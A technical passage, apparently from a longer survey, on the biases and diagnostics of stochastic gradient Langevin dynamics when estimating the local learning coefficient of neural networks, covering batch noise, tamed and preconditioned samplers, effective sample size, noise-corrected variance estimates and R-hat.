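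Vollmer and colleagues propose a more direct correction. Batch gradients add noise, so their modified SGLD injects correspondingly less Gaussian noise. If q is the batch-noise term ε(nβ)²s²/4, then in the one-dimensional model ordinary SGLD inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + q, and the modified version by 1 + q²/4. At q = 0.1, the correction reduces the error in the variance from 10% to 0.25%, but when q is above 4 it increases the error. It also requires the covariance of the batch gradient, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so in practice one would have to approximate it.

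*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) gives the most recent bounds on the sampler's bias. It measures bias by the Wasserstein distance of order two, which is roughly the root-mean-square distance the draws must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bias is at most proportional to the step size if the gradient noise has a finite fourth moment. If only the variance is finite, the bound weakens to one proportional to the square root of the step size.

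They show that this difference is real using noise that is usually zero but very occasionally huge. Its variance stays fixed as the spikes become rarer and larger, and no bound proportional to the step size can cover all such cases. A dataset in which a few examples have enormous gradients might behave like this. The spikes would not change the LLC estimate for a bowl-shaped loss, where the estimate depends only on the variance, but they could for other shapes. The theorem assumes that the target is strongly convex, meaning that the negative log-density curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of weights.

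### When SGLD behaves like plain SGD

Ordinary Bayesian sampling uses β = 1, and practitioners often set the step size inversely proportional to n. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) shows that SGLD with these settings can fail badly on large datasets.

The averaging example shows why. With β = 1, the true posterior variance of u is 1/(2n). Keep a and the batch size m fixed while n grows. The variance of SGLD is

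(1 + an/m) / (2n(1 − a))

which approaches a/(2m(1 − a)) and then stops shrinking. Plain SGD with the same steps, and no injected noise at all, has exactly this limiting variance. The posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulate, but the sampler's distribution doesn't, because nearly all its movement comes from batch noise.

Brosse and colleagues prove a general version. If the loss on every example is smooth and convex, and the total loss is strongly convex with curvature growing in proportion to n, the distance between the long-run distributions of SGLD and SGD shrinks like 1/√n. For Bayesian linear regression with one weight, they prove that the distance between SGLD's long-run distribution and the true posterior does not shrink to zero. In simulated logistic regressions with 100 to 100,000 examples, the mean of a full-gradient sampler approached the best-fitting weights like 1/n, while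 the means of SGLD and SGD leveled off at a constant distance from them.

LLC estimation is less exposed to this because β = 1/log n weakens the effect, but only by a factor of about 14 for a million examples.

Brosse and colleagues also analyze a repair that other researchers had already proposed. It uses a control variate, a quantity with known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. At every step, the sampler computes the batch gradient at the current weights and also at a fixed reference point. In the notation used here, with the trained weights as the reference, it replaces the usual batch gradient by

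∇L_B(w) − ∇L_B(w*) + ∇L_n(w*)

The last term is the full-data gradient at w*, which is zero at a minimum and needs to be computed only once. Near w*, the two batch gradients have almost the same error, so most of it cancels. The remaining error comes from differences in curvature between batches. If the curvature in the bowl example varies from batch to batch with variance v² around its mean of 2, the long-run estimate is 1/(2(1 − a − av²/4)). The noise term no longer contains the factor nβ. With v = 1 and a = 0.05, the estimate is 0.533.

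This modification looks well suited to LLC estimation, where the chain is supposed to stay near w*. But it roughly doubles the gradient computation per step and helps less the further the chain moves from w*. Brosse and colleagues prove that the distance from the modified sampler to the posterior shrinks like 1/√n, but the posterior's own width shrinks at the same rate. Adding data without reducing the step size therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller relative error. Their proof also assumes convexity, which neural network losses lack.

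### Why networks may fall outside the theorems

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares the assumptions of these theorems with the losses of real models. The most serious conflict is over how fast gradients grow. Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that the unadjusted Langevin sampler, which is SGLD with exact gradients, fails to converge for certain polynomial targets. Hutzenthaler and coauthors proved in 2011 that it diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

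Teh and colleagues give the target exp(−w⁴) as an example. Without the noise, one step multiplies w by 1 − 2εw². When |w| is above 1/√ε, this factor is below −1, so the chain jumps across zero and lands further from it, where the gradient is steeper. With ε = 0.01, this happens when |w| is above 10. A chain that somehow reaches 11 moves to about −16, then 61, then −4,400.

Deep linear networks have gradients of this kind. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the squared-error loss of such a network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2M − 1. The gradient is linear only for a single layer, where the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl. The growth conditions therefore fail in exactly the cases where the LLC differs from half the number of weights. The pull towards w* doesn't fix this because it grows only linearly with distance.

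Strong convexity also fails, even for the product loss u²v². At u = v = 0.1, the curvature along one diagonal is −0.02. The loss there is only 0.0001, well within the range the sampler should visit. With nβ = 10,000, the pull would offset this curvature only if γ were above 200. Further out along u = v, the negative curvature grows without limit, so no value of γ makes the localized posterior strongly convex everywhere.

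None of this shows that an actual estimate is wrong. In the exp(−w⁴) example, the density at the edge of the region where the chain becomes unstable is e^(−10,000) times its peak value, so no practical run would reach it. The divergence theorems describe what happens if a chain runs forever, while an LLC estimate comes from a few hundred or a few thousand steps near the trained weights. But the safety margin depends on the step size and on how quickly the loss steepens. It can be small in a network at high nβ, and some of the runs by Lau and colleagues did diverge.

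Hitchcock and Hoogland similarly argue that samplers recover useful information about the neighborhood of a solution, but that existing theorems about global convergence cannot explain why. A useful theorem would bound the error of a finite run near a singular minimum, and they list this as an open problem. Until someone proves such a bound, we can only justify trusting the sampler on neural networks by testing it.

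### Separate step sizes for each weight

When some directions are much steeper than others, a single step size small enough for the steep directions makes sampling slow in the shallow ones. For network A from the previous section, at nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, keeping the step-size bias in the 100 steep directions to about 5% requires ε = 0.00002. The chain's position then decorrelates in about 10 steps along a steep direction, but takes about 50,000 steps along one of the 900 shallow directions.

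Preconditioned SGLD is meant to fix this by giving each weight its own step size. The RMSProp version keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, multiplying the old average by a factor α (typically slightly below 1) and adding 1 − α times the newest squared gradient. It then scales that weight's step size by G, which is roughly one over the square root of the average, so weights with small gradients take larger steps.

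If the step size depends on the current position, however, it changes how long the chain stays in each place. Doubling the step size in a region makes the chain leave about twice as fast, so it spends about half as much time there. An exact sampler corrects for this with an extra drift term, Γ, which contains the derivatives of G with respect to the weights. Since G already depends on gradients, Γ requires second derivatives of the loss, which roughly doubles the time and memory per step.

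The inventors of preconditioned SGLD argued that one can leave Γ out. The running average consists mostly of past gradients, so its derivative with respect to the current weights is only a fraction 1 − α of what it would otherwise be. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, show that this is a mistake. When steps are tiny, the recent past lies almost exactly at the current position. The step size then does depend on where the chain is, and the sampler needs the full Γ. In one dimension, the sampler with the shrunken Γ converges to

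(true posterior density) × G^(−α)

and leaving Γ out altogether corresponds to α = 1. This bias persists with vanishing steps and full-data gradients, so neither of the usual remedies removes it.

Because G is largest where the gradient vanishes, the sampler undersamples the bottom of the loss. Rensmeyer and Niggemann confirmed this on a standard normal distribution with α = 0.9, using ten million steps of size 0.0001. The sampled density had a deep dip where the true density peaks. For the loss u², their formula implies a long-run LLC estimate of (1 + α)/2, which is 0.95 when the correct value is 0.5. An Adam-based sampler they tested instead concentrated too tightly around the peak. For preconditioned SGLD, multiplying Γ by 1/(1 − α) restores the correct limit, but this brings back the extra computation that people wanted to avoid.

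The practical effect on LLC estimates is less clear. At α = 0.9, the running average covers roughly the last ten steps. If the chain crosses its typical range in fewer than ten steps, the average depends only weakly on the current position, and the bias should be much smaller. Batch noise has a similar effect because the squared gradients then mostly reflect the noise, which may be about the same everywhere nearby. In the averaging example, the noise part is larger than the signal by the same factor nβ/m as before, so small batches reduce this bias but worsen another. Rensmeyer and Niggemann note that updating the step sizes only once every few thousand steps would limit the deviation. Effects like these may help explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland found preconditioned SGLD the most effective sampler in their tests despite its theoretical bias.

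### Trading bias for stability

Tamed samplers deal with divergence by dividing the gradient by a number D(w) that grows far from the center, so that no step can overshoot too far. An established example, TUSLA, uses

D(w) = 1 + √a |w|^(2r)

where a is again εnβ/2 and r reflects how fast the gradient grows. If the gradient grows like |w|^(2r+1), the tamed gradient grows only linearly, and the chain stays stable.

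But D is above 1 almost everywhere, including places where the chain was in no danger. For example, D is about 1.22 at a = 0.05 and |w| = 1. If the sampler weakened the gradient by that factor throughout the bowl example, the long-run estimate would rise from 0.526 to about 0.64. This distortion also shrinks slowly, halving only when the step size is cut by a factor of four.

In July 2026, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *RELTA-SGLD*, proposed a lighter version:

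D(w) = √(1 + (K a S(w))²)

S(w) is the amount by which |w|^(2r) exceeds a threshold, and is zero below it. K is a constant that must be large enough for stability. Below the threshold, the sampler is ordinary SGLD. Above it, the denominator is proportional to a instead of √a. Zhou and Chen show that this keeps the inward drift stronger than the overshoot. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the weight lengths visited in an untamed trial run.

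The new tamed sampler's long-run error has a proven bound proportional to the step size in two versions of the Wasserstein distance. The bounds for comparable earlier tamed samplers shrink only like the square root of the step size in one version and the fourth root in the other. Cutting the step size by a factor of 16 cuts the new bound by a factor of 16, but the older ones by factors of only 4 and 2. A sampling test on a quartic loss agreed with the predicted rate. The other experiments tested training, not LLC estimation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the new sampler trained networks better on average than untamed SGLD or TUSLA when instability was a problem, and performed similarly to untamed SGLD when it wasn't.

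The proof of stability allows nonconvex losses and gradients that grow faster than linearly, which makes it more relevant to networks than the older theorems. But it requires that, far from the center, a pull growing like |w|^(2r+1) dominates everything else. The localized posterior's pull grows only linearly, and the loss adds nothing to it along a flat direction. Adding a stronger pull could satisfy the theorem, but it would change the distribution that the sampler is meant to draw from.

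Taming with a distant threshold could still be useful in LLC estimation, since it would not affect a well-behaved chain but would stabilize one that starts to overshoot. However, it can hide steps that are far too large, because the tamed chain still returns a finite number when divergence would have made the problem easy to notice. Anyone using such a sampler should therefore record how often the taming was active.

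## How many independent draws does a run contain, and how noisy is each?

Successive SGLD draws are correlated because each step moves the weights only a little, so a run of 400 draws determines the average loss less precisely than 400 independent draws would. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision, and it can be used to compute an error bar for the LLC estimate. That error bar covers the random error of a finite run but not the sampling bias. Measuring the loss on small batches adds more random error, which can be larger than the LLC itself once it is multiplied by nβ.

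### From correlated draws to an error bar

Suppose a chain has finished its burn-in and yields N values of some quantity, such as the loss. Let σ² be the variance of these values and ρ_t the correlation between values t steps apart. The variance of their average is a sum over all pairs of values:

Var(average) = (σ²/N) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − t/N) ρ_t]

If the run is much longer than the stretch over which values stay correlated, the factor 1 − t/N is close to 1 wherever ρ_t matters. The bracket then becomes the autocorrelation time:

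τ = 1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ρ_3 + …)

The effective sample size (ESS) of N draws with autocorrelation time τ is N/τ. The standard error of their average, called the Monte Carlo standard error, is σ/√ESS, where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw. With an autocorrelation time of 20, about 20 draws give as much information as one independent draw (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025).

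We can calculate the number of independent draws exactly for the one-weight example from the previous section, which has loss u² and exact gradients. At a = 0.05, each step multiplies u by 0.9 and adds noise, so values of u that are t steps apart have correlation 0.9^t. Because u is Gaussian with mean zero, the correlation between its squares is the square of this, so the loss has correlation 0.81^t. Summing the series gives τ = 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5. A run of 400 draws is therefore equivalent to about 42 independent ones.

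The long-run LLC estimate in this example is 0.526, and nβu² has a standard deviation of about 0.74. With an ESS of 42, the standard error is 0.74/√42, or about 0.11. Treating the 400 draws as independent would give 0.04 and overstate the precision threefold. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the estimate would take an ESS of 20,000, or about 190,000 steps.

### One run has many effective sample sizes

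The same 400 draws are equivalent to only 21 independent ones for estimating the average of u, because u has an autocorrelation time of 19. A chain's ESS therefore depends on the quantity being estimated. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that the name wrongly suggests that the whole run is equivalent to an independent sample of that size.

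Anyone who reports an LLC estimate should therefore compute the ESS of the loss, not of a few individual weights. The variance-based estimate needs a separate calculation, because its precision depends on how quickly squared deviations of the loss decorrelate. In the one-weight example, the variance-based estimate has a relative random error of 51% after 400 draws, compared with 22% for the usual estimate.

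Covariances can take far more draws to estimate than averages. Researchers use them to compute susceptibilities, which estimate how a posterior average would change if a given training example counted for more. Suppose the loss on one example has a correlation of 0.05 with the quantity of interest across the sampled weights. When the true correlation is small, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 1/√ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size. With an ESS of 42, the standard error is about 0.15, three times the correlation itself, so even the sign would be unreliable. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the correlation would take an ESS of about 10,000.

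### Small error bars around wrong answers

The average loss is much easier to estimate in large networks. For a quadratic loss in d directions, nβ times the extra loss has mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2), so its relative spread is √(2/d). With a million directions, a single draw is typically within 0.14% of the average. More generally, the volume law gives a relative spread of 1/√λ.

The table shows the relative random error after 400 draws when every direction behaves like the one-weight example.

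| Number of directions | Usual LLC estimate | Variance-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 51% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022% | 16% |

The step-size bias of the usual estimate is 5.3% in every row. With a million directions, the bias is about 240 times the standard error. A narrow error bar on a large network's LLC estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The variance-based estimate does not become more precise as the number of directions grows, because estimating a variance to within a few percent takes hundreds of independent draws in any number of dimensions. Covariances have the same problem.

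*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of sampling a neural network's posterior into three parts. Initialization error remains while the chain still depends on its starting point, discretization error comes from finite steps, and Monte Carlo error comes from the finite number of draws. ESS measures only the Monte Carlo error. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues aim for an ESS of about 10% of the draws, as earlier work reported for a well-established sampler. The example chain does well by that standard, with an ESS of 42 from 400 draws, but its bias is still 5.3%.

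Smaller steps reduce the discretization error but make the draws more correlated. At a = 0.005, the same 400 draws have an ESS of 4. For one weight, the bias is 0.5% but the random error is 70%, so the smaller step isn't worth it. With a million identical directions, the random error is only 0.07%, so the smaller step gives a much better estimate. The best step size is therefore smaller for large networks than for toy examples, as long as the burn-in is lengthened to match and the chain is still long enough to explore the shallow directions.

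### When the ESS itself is wrong

Software estimates the correlations ρ_t from the run itself. This works badly when the run is shorter than the time over which its samples stay correlated. The software computes deviations from the run's own average, and a chain that has drifted slowly through one small region stays close to that average. The estimated correlations then fall off too early, and the ESS comes out too high. In their advice on sampler settings, Cullen and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the step size is so small that the chain freezes and the LLC estimate is near zero.

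A chain can also move quickly in some directions and barely move in others. Network A from earlier has 100 steep directions and 900 shallow ones. If we run the sampler on it with exact gradients for 600 steps, using nβ = 10,000, γ = 1 and ε = 0.00002, and discard the first 200 steps, the steep directions settle during the burn-in and contribute 52.6 to the estimate. The shallow directions have barely begun to spread out, so they contribute 3.6 instead of their long-run 225. The loss trace looks almost level, and its ESS is about 40. The estimate is 56 with a standard error of about 1, while a perfect sampler would give 275.

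Running more chains doesn't remove the bias left over from the starting point. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) explains that this bias depends on how long each chain runs, while extra chains only reduce the variance of the pooled average. A thousand chains of 600 steps would shrink the standard error to about 0.04, but the estimate would still center around 56. LLC chains all start at w*, where the extra loss is zero, so when w* is a minimum, this bias normally makes the estimate too low.

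Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total ESS of at least 400 from at least four chains. They split each chain in half to detect drift and want the eight halves to have an average ESS of at least 50. This threshold is meant to make the estimated variances and correlations trustworthy, so it applies even when a large network's average loss already looks precise. Reaching an ESS of 400 takes about 3,800 draws at an autocorrelation time of 9.5. Cullen and colleagues describe 4 to 8 chains of 200 to 1,000 draws each as typical for LLC estimation, which gives an ESS between 84 and 840 at the same autocorrelation time.

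Vehtari and colleagues also propose two versions of ESS that reveal different problems:

- Bulk-ESS replaces each draw by its rank among all draws, converts the ranks to a bell-shaped scale and computes the ESS of the result. It shows how well the chains cover the center of the distribution, and it works even if the original quantity has infinite variance.
- Tail-ESS records whether each draw lies below the 5% quantile, computes the ESS of that yes-or-no series, does the same for the 95% quantile, and takes the smaller value.

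In one example, a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, four chains produced 4,000 draws of the variation between schools. The bulk-ESS was 67 and the tail-ESS was 82. The sampler had hardly explored small values of this variation, which probably biased the results.

Neither bulk-ESS nor tail-ESS gives the error bar of an LLC estimate, because the estimate is an average of raw losses and both measures use ranks, which ignore how extreme an outlier is. If 2 draws out of 400 have an extra loss 100 times the usual size, they account for a third of the average extra loss, yet both measures could look normal. An analyst needs the ordinary ESS of the raw loss to calculate the error bar, and should also check the loss trace for spikes.

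A quick check is to compute the ESS on the first quarter of the run, the first half and the whole. It should grow in proportion to the number of draws. If it grows more slowly or falls, running the chain for longer is unlikely to fix the problem. A run that is too short can still pass this check, since some problems appear only after many draws.

The choice of formula also matters, because estimated correlations between distant steps are mostly noise and every method has to cut off the sum somewhere. Geyer's rule, the default in most software, adds the correlations in adjacent pairs and stops when a pair's sum is no longer positive. The rule is justified only for reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backwards. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida found it unreliable for a family of non-reversible samplers that carry momentum from step to step. Preconditioned SGLD, whose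 step sizes depend on past gradients, generally isn't reversible either. For such samplers, it is safer to cut the run into long blocks and estimate the error from the variance of the block averages.

### Noise in measuring the loss

So far we have treated the recorded losses as exact. In practice they usually come from the sampler's own batches, so each differs from the full-data loss by a random error. With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.032, or about 2,290 after multiplying by nβ. If the true LLC is 200, the full-data loss varies along the chain with a standard deviation of only about 14 on the same scale.

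Averaging over 400 independent batches reduces the error in measuring the loss to about 114. The error from sampling a finite number of weights would be about 2 at an effective sample size of 42, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring the loss.

Measurement noise also makes ESS useless for judging how well the chain explores. The noise is independent from one step to the next, so the recorded losses look almost uncorrelated. In this example their ESS would be close to 400, and it would be equally high if the chain had hardly moved. The standard error still measures the random error correctly, because σ includes the measurement noise (2,290/√400 is again about 114). Reporting the ESS without the standard error would therefore be misleading.

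The baseline, the loss at the trained weights, can have the same problem. In their tests on deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain per network, averaged the batch losses and subtracted the loss of a single batch at the starting weights. In the example above, that baseline alone would have an error of about 2,290. The error is zero on average, so it adds scatter rather than bias to results over many networks, but an auditor with only one network can't average it out this way.

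Both errors are avoidable. Computing the baseline on the full dataset takes a single pass, about as much computation as evaluating 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples. For the sampled losses, evaluating every batch at the trained weights as well and averaging the differences cancels most of the noise, because an example that is hard at one setting of the weights is usually hard at a nearby one. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.07 per example, the error after 400 batches falls from 114 to about 8. This requires one extra evaluation of the network per step.

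### Subtracting the noise from a variance

Independent measurement noise adds directly to the variance-based estimate, and averaging over more draws does not remove it. In June 2026, Cai proposed a correction called the shift-invariant variance estimator (SIVE).

1. At each retained setting of the weights, draw N fresh batches and compute the loss on each.
2. Average these N losses, and take the variance of the averages along the chain. It contains both real changes in the loss and leftover noise.
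3. Compute the variance among the N losses at each single setting, which comes only from noise, and divide it by N. This estimates the noise left in that setting's average.
4. Subtract the mean of these noise terms from the variance in step 2, and multiply by (nβ)².

Cai proves that the result is unbiased for the variance of the exact loss along that path, whether or not the chain has converged, provided the evaluation batches are independent of the randomness that moves the chain. The theorem covers only measurement noise, so any bias in the path remains in SIVE. SIVE is also more sensitive to step size than the usual estimate. For the loss u² at a = 0.10, the long-run values are 0.617 for the variance and 0.556 for the average, when both should be 0.5.

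Cai first tested SIVE on the losses u² and u²v², in the exact-gradient runs described earlier, with nβ = 10,000. Cai added a hidden constant to the loss and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.002 to each of the 64 measurements per setting. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Loss u² | Loss u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, no noise, true minimum as baseline | 0.53 | 0.40 |
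| Average loss, lowest noisy value as baseline | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected (SIVE) | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Measurement noise accounts for both large errors. Each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, and averaging 64 of them reduces it to 0.00025. The lowest of 70,000 such errors is typically more than four standard deviations below zero, so the lowest recorded loss is about 0.001 too low. Multiplying that error by 10,000 adds roughly 10 to the estimate. The noise also adds 10,000² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate based on the uncorrected variance.

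The correction removes the average effect of the noise but not its scatter. For the loss u², the standard deviation between runs was 0.034 before the correction and 0.036 after it, but the estimate fell from 6.8 to 0.58, so the scatter rose from 0.5% of the estimate to 6%. The scatter is much larger with few measurements per setting. With only 2, the result for u²v² was 1.83 with a standard deviation of 1.20, partly because Cai replaced negative results with zero in these toy runs.

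### A late fall that became a late rise

Cai then applied the method to the five digit-recognition networks described earlier, which had been trained on the standard MNIST images for 100 epochs with plain SGD. At every checkpoint, Cai ran five chains and evaluated 512 batches of 64 images at each step. The table shows five estimates from the same chains, averaged over the networks.

| Epoch | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected | Baseline: checkpoint | Baseline: lowest on path | Baseline: final checkpoint |
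|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell by 242 but the noise term fell by 290, so the corrected estimate rose by 48. The directions of change were the same in all five networks. Each corrected curve reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28% to 39%. The averaged curves show the same contrast from any starting epoch between 30 and 60. An overseer watching the uncorrected curve would have concluded that the fluctuations were still shrinking, but the curve fell because the measurements were getting less noisy.

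The three baseline columns differ only in what they subtract from the same average sampled loss, yet from epoch 40 to 100 one rises and two fall. The estimate rises by 121 when the baseline is the checkpoint's own loss, but falls by 412 when the baseline is fixed at the final checkpoint's sampled loss. The gap of 533 is nβ times the drop in training loss between the two epochs, so the fixed-baseline estimate mostly tracks ordinary training progress. The third column subtracts the lowest loss on the path. In a large network the chain may never come near the bottom of the basin, in which case the estimate measures how much the loss varied during the run, with some added noise from picking the minimum.

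The natural baseline for a checkpoint at a minimum is its own loss on the full dataset. No baseline is reliable for a checkpoint in the middle of training, because none removes the effect of the slope of the loss.

The evidence for the late rise comes from five networks that share one architecture, dataset and training recipe, so it shows that the result is repeatable in that setting but not that it is general. The effect of the correction also depends on the width of the localizing pull. At half the main width, the uncorrected variance fell by 346 and the corrected estimate rose by only 5.5. At twice the main width, the uncorrected variance was roughly flat. At four times the main width, both estimates rose on average, so the correction no longer changed the direction. Noise made up 88% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 at the narrowest width and 62% at the widest, so researchers cannot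 apply a standard correction factor across experiments. The rise itself may also not reflect complexity, as the earlier test with the slope showed.

SIVE also takes a lot of compute in the form Cai used. Evaluating 512 batches of 64 requires 32,768 loss evaluations at every step, more than half the number needed to cover the full 60,000-image training set. With less than twice that compute, Cai could have calculated the full-data loss at every step and had no measurement noise to correct. The method makes more sense for datasets too large for repeated full passes, but Cai has not yet tested it on them.

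## What does agreement between several chains prove?

When several chains give the same average loss, they are probably sampling the same distribution, but that distribution need not be the localized posterior. Chains with the same step size and batch size have the same sampling bias, and in LLC estimation they also start from the same point. R-hat, the usual measure of agreement, therefore does not detect some of the largest errors. Other checks can detect them, and a few need little enough compute to run on large networks.

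### How R-hat works

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed R-hat in 1992. Suppose each chain yields N draws of some quantity, such as the loss. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and V the variance of the chains' averages. Then

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W)

If all chains explore the same distribution, their averages differ only by random error, and R-hat approaches 1 as the chains get longer. If they are stuck in different places, V and R-hat both stay large.

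When chains agree, R-hat depends on ESS, because V is roughly W divided by the ESS of one chain. An R-hat of 1.1, the traditional threshold, therefore corresponds to only about 5 independent draws per chain, and an R-hat of 1.01 to about 50.

The original R-hat formula compares averages over whole chains, so it can miss chains that are still drifting. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of sampling with faster approximations, gives an example in which two chains have an R-hat of 1 because they cover the same range of values, although neither has settled. Split R-hat addresses this by treating the two halves of each chain as separate chains. In the example it is 1.56, which means that the averages of the halves vary about 1.4 times as much as the draws within a half. For another pair of chains, which sample different distributions, both versions give 1.16.

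Vehtari and colleagues also replace the draws with their ranks, as in bulk-ESS. They compute R-hat a second time on each draw's distance from the median, which catches chains with the same center but different spreads. They report the larger of the two R-hat values and recommend a threshold of 1.01.

Many ordinary LLC runs would fail that threshold. In the one-weight example with loss u² and a = 0.05, 400 draws per chain give an ordinary split R-hat of about 1.02 on average, even when nothing is wrong. Getting it down to 1.01 takes roughly 900 draws per chain.

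Nested R-hat, which Margossian and coauthors developed for computers that run thousands of short chains in parallel, avoids this problem. It groups the chains into superchains. All chains in a superchain start at the same point, and each superchain has a different starting point. The formula is

nested R-hat = √(1 + V_s/W_s)

where V_s is the variance of the superchains' averages and W_s is the average variance of the draws within a superchain. Adding chains to each superchain averages out the random error, so what remains in V_s is mostly the influence of the starting points. This version can't be applied to standard LLC estimation, where every chain starts at w*. All the chains then form one superchain, and there is nothing to compare it with.

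### Why a common starting point matters

Gelman and Rubin intended the chains to start at points more widely spread than the target distribution. V is then too large while the chains still depend on their starting points, so an R-hat near 1 is evidence that they no longer do. If all chains start at the same point, V begins at zero, and R-hat can be close to 1 before the chains have explored the target distribution.

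Researchers who estimate the LLC break this rule on purpose, because they want to measure the neighborhood of one set of trained weights, and a chain that started far away would probably measure a different one. Researchers who want to explore a network's whole posterior start their chains from different points. Sommer and colleagues, for example, train a separate network to provide the starting point for each chain.

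Chains can agree even when their estimate is wrong. The 600-step run on network A gave an LLC estimate of 56 instead of 275. With four such chains, the split R-hat of the exact loss averages about 1.03, compared with about 1.02 if the loss were not drifting at all. The chains agree because their losses all climb from the same starting value at the same slow rate.

The weights in each chain drift in their own random direction, so the split R-hat for a weight along a shallow direction is about 3.3. Computing R-hat for a few random combinations of weights would therefore reveal the slow exploration that R-hat for the loss misses.

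Relying on R-hat for the weights would also raise false alarms. In the same short run, the exactly flat directions of network B also have an R-hat of about 3.3, but they don't affect the loss, and the LLC estimate is about 105 when the true value is 100. So a high R-hat for the weights shows that exploration is incomplete, but not whether this matters for the estimate.

Starting some chains elsewhere helps to settle that. Suppose we start a second set of chains for network A at random points around w*, drawn from the Gaussian that the pull alone would produce. After the same 600 steps, they give an estimate of about 499, compared with 56 from the first set. Both sets of loss traces look almost level, but the gap between the estimates shows that the chains have not converged. The first set is approaching 275 from below and the second from above.

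This is harder in a real network. With a million weights and γ = 1, such a starting point lies about 1,000 units from w*. It may be in a different basin, or the gradients there may be so steep that the chain diverges. A smaller displacement would still be useful if it started the chains at a loss somewhat above the expected average.

### Agreement on the wrong value

R-hat also fails to detect errors caused by batch noise, even in chains that have run long enough. In the averaging example at a = 0.05, where the correct LLC is 0.5, the long-run estimate was 0.526 with exact gradients and 3.16 with batches of 100. If the batch noise is Gaussian, it widens the distribution of u by the same factor within every chain and between chains. This factor cancels in V/W, so R-hat behaves the same with batches as with exact gradients. Running the chains for longer brings R-hat closer to 1 without correcting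 the estimate.

The formula uses only the draws, not the loss function or the localized posterior, so it cannot show that every chain is sampling the wrong distribution.

Noisy loss measurements can even hide real disagreement between chains. In the earlier case of a million training examples and batches of 1,000, the noise in each recorded loss has a standard deviation of about 2,290 after multiplication by nβ. If two chains of 400 draws settle at LLC values of 200 and 300, the split R-hat would be about 3.8 with exact losses but about 1.000 with the recorded batch losses, because the noise greatly inflates W. R-hat for the loss is therefore informative only if the analyst evaluates the loss on the full dataset, or on a large fixed sample of it.

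Chains can also all miss the same region because of the shape of the target distribution. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida describe the standard example, Neal's funnel, which has a wide mouth and a narrow neck. A step size that works well in the mouth is too large for the neck, so the chain stays out of the neck. Its trace plot can look well mixed even though its averages are biased. The product loss u²v² has a similar geometry, since the arms of its cross-shaped valley get narrower further from the center. Chains with the same step size will tend to sample the same regions poorly, so their averages will agree even if they are biased.

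### Weights and outputs in Bayesian neural networks

Most published evidence on chain agreement in neural networks comes from researchers who sample the weights to make predictions with error bars. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and coauthors used 512 specialized processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that follows long gradient-guided paths and corrects for its step-size error. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on a set of small photographs and about 98% on film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights, but very high for enough of them to show that the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

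One reason is symmetry, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings. Two chains that settle in different orderings have different weights but can produce identical predictions.

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same contrast in small networks trained on simulated data. Across four priors and three dataset sizes, the highest R-hat of any output was 1.021. The diagnostics for the weights were generally worse, particularly under the new priors. In one case the highest output R-hat was 1.005, but there were 0.59 divergent transitions per draw. A divergent transition is a step on which the sampler's numerical simulation becomes very inaccurate, and many of them can mean that the chains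 are missing part of the posterior.

Arnstad and colleagues tried smaller steps and other settings, which generally improved the diagnostics for the weights but did not appreciably change the predictions. This is decent evidence that the outputs were robust in these networks. However, they caution that poor convergence of the weights compromises uncertainty estimates even when it does little harm to performance.

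Chains that start from separately trained networks may never agree on the weights, so Sommer and colleagues use a chainwise R-hat, which cuts each chain into four pieces and compares the pieces only with each other. It measures whether a chain has settled locally, which is closer to what LLC estimation needs. Their sampler had better chainwise values than an established one, but all the values stayed well above 1.1. They acknowledge that skipping the correction for step size, running short chains and starting from trained networks bias the sampled distribution. Even so, their predictions on six small datasets were as good as or better than those of the established sampler.

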